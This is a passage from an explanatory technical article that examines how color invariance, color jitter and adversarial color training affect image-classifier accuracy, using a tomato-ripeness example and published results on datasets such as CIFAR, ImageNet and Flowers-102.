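A more complicated classifier can't improve on this robust accuracy. The adversary can move every color score by ε toward the other class, which leaves two groups whose averages are ±(2 − ε) in color and ±1 in shape. Even a classifier that knows exactly what the adversary did can't separate these groups with an accuracy above Φ(√((2 − ε)² + 1)). Bhagoji and colleagues prove the corresponding result for normally distributed classes with any number of features.

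The last column of the table shows what happens to the ordinary weights, (2, 1), under the same attack.

| ε | Best robust weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary weights under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 98.7% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 1) | 96.3% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| 1.75 | (0.25, 1) | 92.7% | 84.9% | 74.9% |
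| 2 | (0, 1) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 67.3% |

At ε = 2, half the distance between the class averages, the adversary can move the average color of both classes to zero. Color then no longer helps tell the classes apart, so the best robust classifier uses only shape. A larger ε has no further effect because the color weight is already zero.

Strict invariance to color shifts would require a weight of zero on color. This would reduce clean accuracy by the full 14.6 points even for a bound of ε = 0.1, where robustness reduces it by almost nothing.

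### Why most of the cost comes late

Clean accuracy falls by 0.4 points as ε rises from 0 to 1. Most of the total loss, about 12 points, occurs between ε = 1.5 and ε = 2.

A small change in the weights changes few answers. Moving from (2, 1) to (1, 1) matters only for tomatoes whose two scores disagree and nearly cancel. For example, a tomato with a color score of 1 and a shape score of −1.5 has a total of 0.5 under the old weights and −0.5 under the new ones, so the answer changes from "ripe" to "unripe". Such tomatoes are rare, and ripe and unripe ones are almost equally common among them. Many of the changed answers therefore go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by less than the share of answers that change.

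As ε nears 2, shape begins to outweigh strong evidence from color. A tomato with a color score of 3 and a shape score of −0.5 is almost certainly ripe. With the weights for ε = 1.75, its total is 0.25, so the classifier correctly labels it ripe. At ε = 2, its total is −0.5, and the classifier labels it unripe.

The pattern also holds for other numbers. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, study two equally common, normally distributed classes and an adversary that can shift every feature by up to ε. They prove that, for small ε, the best robust classifier's loss in clean accuracy grows at most in proportion to ε². Where the loss does grow at that rate, halving a small ε cuts the loss to about a quarter.

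For a rough sense of scale, suppose the two class averages are at the tomato hues of 7.5° and 97.5°. They are 90° apart, so one unit of ε corresponds to 22.5°. A worst-case bound of 22.5° would then lower clean accuracy by 0.4 points, and one of 45° would remove everything that color contributes. The scale would be different for classes with closer averages or a wider spread. The example also assumes that labels stay fixed as the color shifts, but a wide enough bound can allow shifts that change the true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem.

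### When one class is rarer

In the two-score example, clean accuracy falls because the adversary can attack color but not shape. If it could instead move the pair of scores a distance ε in any direction, it would push each image straight toward the other class, shrinking both averages in the same proportion. The best weights would remain (2, 1), so robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves this for two equally common classes. It also shows that the cost returns when one class is more common, regardless of the training method or the amount of data, because a classifier under attack has weaker evidence and should rely more on how common each class is.

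The effect is visible with the color score alone if the averages stay at ±2 but 80% of the tomatoes are ripe. The best cutoff is then −ln(4) / (2(2 − ε)), where 4 is the ratio of ripe to unripe fruit. It is −0.35 without an adversary, −0.69 for ε = 1 and −1.39 for ε = 1.5. As the cutoff falls, the classifier calls more of the unaltered fruit ripe.

| ε | Clean accuracy, all fruit | Clean accuracy, unripe fruit |
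|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 90.4% |
| 1.5 | 94.6% | 73.0% |

At ε = 1.5, overall accuracy falls by less than 4 points, but the classifier misses more than a quarter of the unripe fruit. Accuracy on ripe fruit rises slightly. A sorting machine built to find the rare unripe tomatoes would therefore get much worse at its task than the drop in overall accuracy suggests.

### When invariance raises accuracy

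Invariant networks sometimes do better than networks that use color, even though the unavoidable cost of invariance can't be negative. One reason is that the test colors may differ from the training colors. Another is that when color is only a weak clue, a network with little training data may do better without it.

Lengyel and colleagues studied the second situation with another version of MNIST. This time the task was only to name the digit, so there were ten classes. Each digit had a characteristic hue, and the ten hues were spaced 36° apart on the color wheel. The hue of each image varied around its digit's characteristic hue with a chosen standard deviation, σ. At σ = 0, all images of a digit had the same hue, so hue alone identified it. At very large σ, the hues were nearly random, and only shape was useful. For each σ, the networks were trained on 1,000 images and tested on 10,000.

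The equivariant network outperformed the ordinary one at every σ, but its invariant version overtook it once σ reached about 48°. Lengyel and colleagues explain that above this value, color is no longer informative and only uses up the network's capacity.

Hue still carries some information about the digit at the crossover, σ = 48°. A classifier that used only hue would pick the digit with the nearest characteristic hue, and it would be right whenever an image's hue lay within 18° of its own digit's hue. This happens about 87% of the time with σ = 12° and about 29% of the time with σ = 48°, compared with 10% for random guessing. But a network that already recognizes most digits by shape gains little from such a weak cue, and it has only 1,000 images from which to learn how much weight to give it. This suggests that the crossover is the point where using color starts to hurt accuracy more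 than it helps. With more training images, it would probably come at a larger σ.

The invariant network in this test could also still detect some color differences, because it is invariant only to hue steps of 120° and not to smaller changes. Those steps covered every color in the three-color test, but here many hues lay in between. Lengyel and colleagues give this as the reason it did better than an ordinary network trained on gray images. The gray network's accuracy fell from 89.89% at σ = 0 to 79.94% with practically random hues, perhaps because different hues produce different gray levels, so the gray images also kept a little color information.

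Color jitter, like built-in invariance, lowered accuracy when σ was small and raised it when σ was large. An engineer who knows roughly how much color varies within each class, compared with how much it differs between classes, can therefore predict whether jitter is likely to help.

A different definition of invariance would make the cost in this test far higher. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, study features that must contain no statistical information about a chosen attribute. Their limits, like the one for recoloring sets, hold for any training method and any amount of data. If the attribute is hue and σ = 0, knowing the digit is enough to know its hue. Features without information about hue therefore can't contain any about the digit, and accuracy falls to 10%. A classifier that uses only shape would violate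 this requirement, even though recoloring the image never changes its answer. Research on fairness and privacy often uses the statistical definition, and its results don't directly apply to color jitter.

### Losses that better training could reduce

When researchers compare an invariant network with an ordinary one, the difference mixes the unavoidable cost with the failings of both networks. Let a network's shortfall be the gap between its accuracy and the best accuracy possible for a classifier of its kind. Then:

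measured gap = unavoidable cost + shortfall of the invariant network − shortfall of the ordinary network

Suppose a perfect classifier that uses color would score 100% on the three-color test. A color-invariant classifier can score at most 33.3%, so the unavoidable cost of invariance is 66.7 points. The invariant version of the equivariant network fell 3.9 points short of its 33.3% ceiling, and the ordinary network fell 28.4 points short of 100%. The measured gap between them is therefore 66.7 + 3.9 − 28.4 = 42.2 points. This gap underestimates the unavoidable cost by about 24 points because the ordinary network made poor use of color. The gap between the equivariant network and its invariant version is 61.9 points, which is much closer to 66.7.

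The measured gap can also be negative. Color jitter raised accuracy on the unaltered Stanford Cars images, where the unavoidable loss of accuracy was close to zero and jitter brought the network closer to the best achievable accuracy.

Invariance can also increase a network's shortfall by making the task harder to learn. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that had to push one object to the left and another to the right. Its network was built to treat mirror images alike, which would normally make left and right impossible to tell apart. But Wang and colleagues divided the gray scale into ten bands and shaded the left side of the workspace from the odd-numbered bands and the right side from the even-numbered ones. No scene's mirror image ever occurred, so invariance didn't make any errors unavoidable. The invariant network still succeeded in only 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for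 an ordinary network. The ordinary network could use left and right directly, while the invariant one had to learn the pattern of bands. A hue-invariant network would have a similar difficulty with the wide shots of tomatoes, since it would have to compare the fruit with the leaves instead of detecting red.

Network size also affects accuracy. The equivariant network stores several color versions of each feature, so Lengyel and colleagues had to make it narrower to keep the number of parameters the same, going from 64 channels to 55 in one standard design. They acknowledge that this narrowing reduces accuracy on tasks where sharing features between colors isn't useful. A larger network could recover that loss, but an invariant network of any size would still score no higher than 33.3% in the three-color test.

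Adversarial training can add error beyond the unavoidable minimum. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error for pairs of classes from three image collections, with an adversary that could change individual pixels by a limited total amount. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than this minimum, and the gap widened as the adversary grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, training failed beyond a certain adversary strength, even though useful robust accuracy was still possible according to the calculated minimum.

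These were pixel changes, and the gap may differ for hue shifts, which give an adversary far fewer options to search. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They find that a robust classifier could nearly match the clean accuracy of the best ordinary one if the bound is small enough, but note that practical training methods rarely achieve this.

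## What does random color augmentation cost in practice?

The effect of color jitter depends on whether the network learns from labels. With labels, training can preserve color information that still helps predict the class after jitter, because using it lowers the loss. Without labels, a common method trains the network to give matching features to two altered copies of the same image. If the copies differ in color, any feature that depends on that difference raises the loss.

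### Learning without labels

Engineers call this method self-supervised learning, and they use it because unlabeled photographs are plentiful. The program crops, flips and recolors an image at random, does so again to make another copy, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the usual loss for the version known as contrastive learning:

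L = −log [ exp(q · k⁺ / τ) / ( exp(q · k⁺ / τ) + sum over k⁻ of exp(q · k⁻ / τ) ) ]

Here q stands for the features of one copy, k⁺ for those of the other copy, and each k⁻ for the features of a different image. The product q · k measures similarity and lies between −1 and 1, and the constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to it. With τ = 0.5 and a single other image whose similarity to the first copy is 0.1, the loss is 0.18 if the two copies of a tomato have a similarity of 0.9. If their different colors reduce that similarity to 0.5, the loss doubles to 0.37. Training therefore pushes the network toward features that change little when the image is recolored.

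Small hue shifts alone need not remove all color information. With a hue setting of 0.1, copies of the ripe tomato have hues from −28.5° to 43.5°, and copies of the unripe one from 61.5° to 133.5°. A feature that only separated reds from greens would have the same value for every copy of the same fruit. But the usual recipe also turns some copies gray. The two tomatoes have gray levels of about 100 and 152, and a brightness setting of 0.4 spreads these to 60–140 and 91–213, so a gray copy at level 120 could come from either fruit. If its features must match those of both red copies and green copies, red and green must have the same features.

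After this training, engineers usually freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features, using labels. The classifier can't use color information that the features no longer contain, but some survives because the loss applies to the output of a small extra module, and the classifier takes the features from before that module. Xiao and colleagues measured this for rotation by training a linear classifier to identify which of four angles an image had been rotated to. Its accuracy was 61.1% on features from ordinary contrastive training and 43.3% when that training had included random rotation, compared with 25% for guessing.

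Engineers recolor images despite this loss because two crops of one photograph tend to share their colors. As Zini and colleagues explain, a network could then match the crops by color alone, without learning complex shapes or textures. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that contrastive learning is vulnerable to such shortcuts. When a simple feature is enough to match two copies of an image, the network may learn it and suppress more useful ones. In one of the paper's examples, networks learned to represent an object in the background instead of the digit they were supposed to represent.

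Recoloring seems to help mainly when combined with cropping. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyzes a simplified recoloring that rescales the brightness of each channel. If a crop contains only one kind of object, this recoloring halves the smallest distance between different images of the same class, which makes the class easier to group. The paper cites an earlier measurement in which a linear classifier reached 56.3% accuracy after training with crops and color changes, but only 18.8% with color changes alone.

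### Small pictures of objects and flowers

In 2022, Zini and colleagues measured both the benefit and the cost of random color augmentation. They used SimSiam, a method that compares only copies of the same image, to train a network without labels on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel pictures in 100 classes. They then trained linear classifiers on the network's features, one for CIFAR-100 and one for Flowers-102, with the flower photographs shrunk to 32 pixels. In the table, "Default jitter" includes random conversion to gray, and "Lighting" is a recoloring that imitates natural changes in the color of light. Their own method, Planckian Jitter, combines this recoloring with brightness and contrast changes.

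| Color changes in training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Default jitter | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| Default jitter without gray | 41.96% | 36.96% |
| Hue and saturation only | 32.46% | 39.11% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.78% | 41.96% |
| Lighting only | 36.10% | 39.51% |
| Planckian Jitter | 47.31% | 42.75% |

Default jitter raised accuracy by 18 points on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 6.5 points on flowers. Without the conversion to gray, the scores were within half a point of those with no color change. In this experiment, both the benefit on CIFAR-100 and the harm on flowers therefore came from gray copies in combination with jitter.

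Altering only hue and saturation, or only brightness and contrast, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by about 10 points, yet altering all four together left it unchanged, which is hard to explain. Zini and colleagues fixed the random seed and give no error margins, so runs with other seeds might give different figures. Default jitter did worse on flowers than Planckian Jitter with all four learning methods tested. The gap was 12.8 points with SimSiam, 9.7 with SimCLR and 13.7 with Barlow Twins, but only 1.4 with VICReg.

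### Larger pictures

The accuracy loss on flowers did not carry over to larger images. Zini and colleagues repeated the experiment at 64 pixels, training on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and at 224 pixels, training on the full ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers on four other datasets. The researchers did not report 224-pixel results for a network trained without color changes.

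| Test set | No color change, 64 px | Default jitter, 64 px | Planckian, 64 px | Default jitter, 224 px | Planckian, 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 37.65% | 46.27% | 52.35% | 93.16% | 90.29% |
| Birds | 18.76% | 19.36% | 25.12% | 54.52% | 56.28% |
| Vegetables and fruit | 24.07% | 23.92% | 28.94% | 67.63% | 65.84% |
| Textures | 35.82% | 26.01% | 32.51% | 71.44% | 77.42% |

At 64 pixels, default jitter raised accuracy on flowers by 8.6 points compared with no color change, made almost no difference on birds or on vegetables and fruit, and lowered accuracy on textures by almost 10 points. At 32 pixels, it had lowered accuracy on flowers, but the training images also differed between the two resolutions, so resolution alone may not explain the reversal.

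At 224 pixels, default jitter beat Planckian Jitter by 2.9 points on flowers and 1.8 on VegFru, a dataset of vegetables and fruit, but trailed it by 1.8 on birds and 6.0 on textures. The two scored almost the same on a fifth dataset, photographs of social events. Color may matter less on VegFru than its subject suggests, because its 292 classes are kinds of produce rather than stages of ripeness, and some kinds, such as carrots, have distinctive shapes.

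Zini and colleagues suggest that large flower photographs contain so much shape and texture that color adds little. To test this, they removed fine detail from the flower images by shrinking and re-enlarging them, and did not retrain the networks. At full resolution, the default-jitter network scored 91.9% and the Planckian one 89.2%. On images that had been shrunk to 64 pixels, they scored 49.2% and 70.1%, respectively. The default-jitter network lost more accuracy because it had relied more on fine detail.

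On gray copies of the flower images, the default-jitter network's accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.5%, while the Planckian network's fell from 89.0% to 21.4%. The default-jitter network made little use of color and was still more accurate on the original photographs. A network can therefore classify detailed flower pictures well with little use of color, which it can't do when the pictures are small or blurry.

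### Restoring color to the features

Comparing two separately trained networks can't separate the effect of losing color from the augmentation's other effects. Xiao and colleagues reduced this problem by training one network with several output branches. One branch learned to ignore changes of color, rotation and texture, while each of the others remained sensitive to one of these changes. The color branch, for example, had to match copies of an image with the same color jitter and distinguish copies with different jitter. A linear classifier could then use the fully invariant features alone or together with features from the other branches.

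The network was trained without labels on about 125,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy of the linear classifiers on those 100 classes, on 1,010 species from the iNaturalist collection of wildlife photographs, and on flowers with ten training examples per class.

| Features | ImageNet, 100 classes | iNaturalist | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant only | 78.5% | 38.5% | 77.6% |
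| Invariant and color | 79.7% | 42.9% | 79.5% |
| Invariant and rotation | 81.5% | 41.4% | 80.0% |
| Invariant and texture | 80.3% | 43.0% | 80.5% |
| All four | 82.2% | 45.9% | 81.9% |

Adding color-sensitive features raised accuracy by 4.4 points on wild species but by only 1.2 points on ImageNet classes. This fits the idea that color matters more for telling similar species apart. On flowers, though, color helped less than rotation or texture.

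Part of each gain may come from giving the classifier more features. Xiao and colleagues checked this with an ordinary contrastive network that had extra branches, all trained to ignore every augmentation. It reached 43.4% on iNaturalist and 80.5% on flowers. The network whose branches kept color, rotation and texture information reached 45.9% and 81.9%, which is 2.5 and 1.4 points higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of color, and the 4.4-point gain probably overstates how much jitter had reduced accuracy.

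### Plant species, one change at a time

Plant identification is a demanding test because a classifier must distinguish thousands of similar species. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species, about 50 per species. To test the features, they classified each new photograph by the labels of the training images with the most similar features.

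All the networks trained on random crops and mirror images. Most also trained on color jitter and a selection of other changes. Among these, solarization inverts the brightest pixels, posterization reduces the number of color levels, and an affine change rotates, shifts, scales or slants the picture.

| Changes added to crops and mirror images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 3.70% |
| Jitter, gray, blur, solarization | 9.70% |
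| Jitter, gray, blur | 9.96% |
| Jitter, posterization, affine | 10.35% |
| Jitter, posterization, affine, gray | 9.83% |
| Jitter, posterization, affine, blur | 8.76% |
| None, but trained with labels | 10.61% |

Adding gray copies to the best set lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, about a twentieth of the total. Adding blur lowered it by 1.6 points, so on these plants losing fine detail reduced accuracy more than losing color in some of the copies. Moummad and colleagues conclude that standard augmentation sets suit plant recognition poorly. The standard set was still far better than crops and mirror images alone.

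The comparison doesn't show whether jitter helps or hurts, because every set with added color changes includes it. The 0.5-point difference is also small, and the table has no error margins. The network trained with labels is a weak upper limit because it had no added changes and might have improved with them.

### Jitter in supervised training

Lengyel's group trained ordinary supervised networks on eight datasets, with and without color jitter. Jitter helped most on Stanford Cars, where it raised accuracy by about four points. The hue-shifted columns average over shifts around the whole color wheel.

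| Dataset | Original, no jitter | Original, jitter | Change | Hue-shifted, no jitter | Hue-shifted, jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 76.54% | 80.59% | +4.05 | 55.59% | 80.65% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 69.87% | 72.71% | +2.84 | 37.56% | 72.30% |
| Caltech-101 | 71.61% | 73.93% | +2.32 | 51.14% | 73.61% |
| Flowers-102 | 66.79% | 68.75% | +1.96 | 13.41% | 68.44% |
| STL-10 | 83.80% | 83.91% | +0.11 | 67.60% | 83.71% |
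| ImageNet | 69.71% | 69.37% | −0.34 | 54.72% | 67.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.69% | 93.03% | −0.66 | 85.26% | 92.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.28% | 69.23% | −2.05 | 47.01% | 69.12% |

Jitter raised accuracy by 2 points on flowers and lowered it by 2 points on CIFAR-100. One might expect the opposite, since flowers are known for their colors and CIFAR-100 contains many manufactured objects. The CIFAR-100 difference is well outside the variation between runs, which Lengyel and colleagues put at 0.2 points without jitter and 0.4 with it. The flower result is less certain, because accuracy without jitter varied by about 0.9 points.

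A network's reliance on color also doesn't predict whether jitter will raise or lower its accuracy. Without jitter, the flower network's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 13.4% when the hue shifted, the largest drop on any dataset. Jitter removed almost all of this sensitivity, yet accuracy on the original flowers rose. The network trained without jitter had relied heavily on color, but this reliance wasn't necessary to reach 66.8%.

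CIFAR-100's small images may explain part of its accuracy loss. At 32 pixels, an image has little texture and only a rough outline, so the network has fewer ways to compensate for missing color. However, default jitter greatly improved self-supervised results on CIFAR-100 at the same image size. There, the network had to learn its features without labels, and recoloring blocked an easy shortcut. Labels already discourage shortcuts that don't help identify the class, so jitter helps less in supervised training.

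The effect of color jitter also depends on the network's design. In a color-equivariant network, jitter raised accuracy on flowers by 6 points, from 68.2% to 74.2%, and lowered it on CIFAR-100 by 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

### How jitter can pay for the color it removes

Jitter can raise accuracy on unaltered images because it also makes overfitting harder. A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training images that don't recur in new ones. For example, if the training set has only a few photographs of one flower species and they all happen to have a bluish cast, a network could learn to identify the species by the cast. Jitter changes the cast each time a photograph appears, so the network has to learn more reliable features.

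Hernández-García and König (2019), in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, compared data augmentation with two standard regularizers (methods that limit overfitting): weight decay, which penalizes large connection strengths, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Augmentation alone adapted more easily to different network designs and amounts of data than the other two methods, which needed retuning. The comparison supports the general benefit of augmentation but doesn't isolate the effect of color changes.

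The net effect of jitter in supervised training is therefore the accuracy gained by reducing overfitting minus the accuracy lost by removing color information. Overfitting is usually worse with little data, which fits several rows of the table. Flowers-102 has only 8,189 photographs for training and testing together, and jitter helped. Most ImageNet classes have 1,300 training images each, and jitter made little difference. If this explanation is right, jitter could start to reduce accuracy on flowers once an engineer collects more photographs.

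A gain from jitter doesn't show that ignoring color was useful in itself, since other methods also limit overfitting. Lengyel and colleagues tried AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. It raised accuracy on flowers from 66.8% to 75.5%, a gain of 8.7 points compared with 2.0 for jitter. On CIFAR-100, where jitter had lowered accuracy, AugMix raised it from 71.3% to 72.6%. AugMix beat jitter on the original images of six of the seven datasets they tried it on, all except Caltech-101.

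The AugMix network still depended on color and scored only 16.0% on hue-shifted flowers. AugMix would have been the better choice on most of these datasets for anyone expecting test colors to match training colors. If the colors might shift a lot, jitter offers protection that AugMix doesn't.

### Losses hidden by the average

Average accuracy can stay the same while some classes improve and others get worse. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported that augmentation affects ImageNet classes very unequally. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) describes this result as covering both cropping and color jitter. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) investigates the causes, mostly for random cropping, with a smaller test of color jitter.

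The jitter test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with strong cropping, with jitter applied to half the images at a setting of 0.1 for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. This raised average accuracy by 0.1 points. Most classes improved, but a significant number got worse, and the added confusions were often between classes that differ in color or texture. Stronger or more frequent jitter lowered average accuracy. A hue setting of 0.1 is modest for color augmentation, but it allows shifts of up to 36°, which was apparently enough to blur some color differences.

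Kirichenko and colleagues plot the changes for jitter without giving numbers for individual classes, but their cropping results show that a higher average can hide losses on some classes. The crop setting with the best overall accuracy, 76.8%, scored 53.9% on the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most. A milder setting scored 74.7% overall and 59.1% on those classes. An engineer looking only at the average would choose strong cropping and miss the 5-point loss on those 50 classes.

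Some of the apparent harm comes from the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although many pictures show several objects or fit more than one class. For example, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, and augmentation can change which one a network predicts. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every label human reviewers judged plausible, the average drop for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. They did not report this correction for jitter, so for some of the classes that jitter seemed to harm, the network may also have only switched between acceptable labels.

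The remaining harm comes from augmentation that makes images of one class look like those of another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network starts to classify wheels as cars. Similarly, color jitter can turn ripe tomatoes green but keep the label "ripe", so the network starts to classify unripe tomatoes as ripe.

Turning off augmentation only for the class it harms can lower that class's accuracy further. In the tomato example, this would remove the recolored pictures labeled "unripe" but leave the green pictures labeled "ripe" in the training set. Balestriero's group had tried this approach with cropping, and when Kirichenko and colleagues repeated it, accuracy on the 50 harmed classes dropped from 53.9% to 43.0%.

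Reducing the augmentation of the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car" in the wheel example, gave better results. Doing this for 50 classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes to 56.3% and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. For tomatoes, the equivalent would be to narrow the hue shifts applied to ripe fruit. The experiments used crops rather than color, but the mechanism is the same whenever altered images of one class overlap with another.

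*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a later method that tries to limit the harm during training by treating the problem as a two-player game. The paper measures the harm as the increase in the range of accuracies across classes when augmentation is switched on, and reports that the method reduces this increase.

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training another network with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, a check that also works for jitter. For each class, the comparison should count both the images the network misses and the images it wrongly assigns to that class. In ripeness grading, the second count would show how many unripe tomatoes the network trained with jitter grades as ripe, even if its overall accuracy had gone up.

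## What does training on worst-case color changes cost?

Adversarial color training lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 16 points in the main experiments on it. The largest losses come from experiments that also trained against pixel noise and rotation, so color accounts for only part of them. The clearest loss of a color signal occurred in a robot that had to choose between a red ball and a blue one, but it was trained on random color changes rather than worst-case ones.

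### Searching for the worst hue

A hue shift is a single number, δ, that applies to every pixel of the image. Hsiung and colleagues find a damaging value by gradient ascent:

1. Pick a starting value of δ at random from the permitted interval.
2. Shift the image's hue by δ, run the network, and compute the loss for the original label.
3. Find the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it would change if δ grew slightly.
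4. Raise δ by a fixed step if the slope is positive, or lower it by the same step if the slope is negative.
5. If δ has left the interval, move it back to the nearest end.
6. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

In symbols, one round is:

new δ = clip( δ + α × sign(dL/dδ) )

Here α is the step size, the sign is +1 or −1, and "clip" means moving the value back into the interval.

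The program computes the slope with the chain rule. Raising the hue of the tomato pixel (200, 60, 40) by one degree adds about 2.7 to its green channel and leaves red and blue unchanged. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, gives the effect of each channel of each pixel on the loss. The program multiplies each effect by the channel's rate of change with hue and sums the products over the image.

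The rates change abruptly at certain hues. Beyond 60°, for example, the tomato's green channel stops rising and its red channel starts to fall. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had trouble with these abrupt changes when converting RGB to HSV, and ran their main experiments in other color spaces.

Suppose the interval is −30° to 30° and the search takes seven steps. Hsiung and colleagues set the step size to 2.5 times the width of the interval, divided by twice the number of steps, which gives 10.7° here. If the search starts at −5° and the loss keeps rising toward green, δ goes to 5.7°, 16.4° and 27.1°. The next step would reach 37.8°, so the program sets δ to 30°, and the network trains on an orange tomato with the label "ripe".

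The search over saturation works the same way, except that δ multiplies the saturation instead of adding to it. If δ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3, the tomato's saturation of 0.80 can fall to 0.56 or rise to the maximum of 1.

Gradient ascent can stop at a shift that is the worst only among nearby shifts. If a network fails on both green and purple tomatoes, the starting value determines which failure the search approaches. A coarse step can also jump over a narrow range of damaging hues. Hsiung and colleagues tested their networks over the whole color wheel in ten steps of 45° each. Their ordinary network still scored 81.8% on CIFAR-10 at the worst hues they found. Lengyel and colleagues' ordinary network averaged 85.3% on the same dataset over hues that were not chosen to cause errors. The networks differ, but a worst case so close to an average suggests that the search missed many damaging hues.

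For hue alone, a program could try every whole degree. The number of combinations grows quickly when several kinds of change act together, and ten values for each of five kinds would mean 100,000 versions of every image. Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to avoid trying every combination.

### Color mixed with pixel noise and rotation

Hsiung and colleagues' method, generalized adversarial training, searches for the worst values of six kinds of image change and applies the changes one after another.

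| Change | Permitted interval |
|---|---|
| Hue | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 added, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° |
| Pixel noise on ImageNet | up to 4 levels out of 255 per channel |
| Pixel noise on CIFAR-10 | up to 8 levels out of 255 per channel |

The hue interval covers the whole wheel, while the other intervals are much narrower.

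The researchers took a network already adversarially trained against pixel noise and trained it further on all six changes. The table compares three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Each column after the first gives accuracy in percent when the search uses only one kind of change.

| Training | Clean | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
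| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Pixel noise only | 62.4 | 38.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 51.0 | 33.5 |
| Generalized | 60.0 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 25.2 |

Generalized training lowered clean accuracy by 16.1 points and did not measurably change accuracy under the hue search, where the difference of 0.1 points was far smaller than the reported variation of 2.5 points. It did make the network's answers more stable. The hue search overturned 17.7% of its correct answers, compared with 34.3% for the ordinary network. But the ordinary network started with so many more correct answers that it was at least as accurate under each individual change except pixel noise. The generalized network was more accurate when the changes were combined. Under all five changes other than pixel noise, it scored 38.9% and the ordinary network scored 20.6%.

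We can't tell how much of the 16.1-point loss is due to color. Training against pixel noise alone accounts for 13.7 points, and the other 2.4 combine the effects of rotation, brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. The loss from color may be larger than 2.4 points, because accuracy under pixel noise fell from 33.5% to 25.2% at the same time. Giving up some resistance to noise may have raised clean accuracy and hidden part of the loss from color.

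The results on SVHN and CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images, were quite different. SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, and a digit's color is unrelated to which digit it is. The pixel-noise networks for the two datasets were trained with different losses, and the SVHN networks were also wider.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, hue | SVHN, clean | SVHN, hue |
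|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| Pixel noise only | 87.0% | 70.8% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| Generalized | 82.3% | 81.2% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

On SVHN, generalized training lowered clean accuracy by only 2 points and produced a more accurate network than training against pixel noise alone. This is consistent with the idea that training on large hue changes does little harm to accuracy when color carries no class information. However, the ordinary network lost only about 2 points under the hue search, so there was little to gain from the training.

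*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another experiment on these digits, in which a generative model learned to produce versions of each image with different hues. Training on these versions did worse than the ordinary methods because the dataset already had many background colors. The work concludes that searching for the worst variation is more effective when the data are this diverse.

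Hsiung and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its contribution. They replaced the worst-case search for color, brightness, contrast and rotation with random changes, and kept the adversarial pixel noise. In the best of three versions, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.4%, compared with 83.4% for the full method on the same network design. Accuracy under the five combined changes was 47.5%, compared with 67.8%. Searching for the worst changes seems to have lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and raised accuracy under the combined changes by about 20 points. These figures combine the effects of color and rotation, and the researchers did not train any network against color changes alone.

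### Training against color changes alone

Laidlaw and Feizi did train networks against color changes alone. Their method, ReColorAdv, searches for a function that maps every color in the image to a new color. Pixels of the same color get the same new color, but different colors can move in different directions. For example, the search could make the tomato slightly more orange and the leaves slightly yellower, which no single hue shift can do. A penalty keeps similar colors moving in similar directions.

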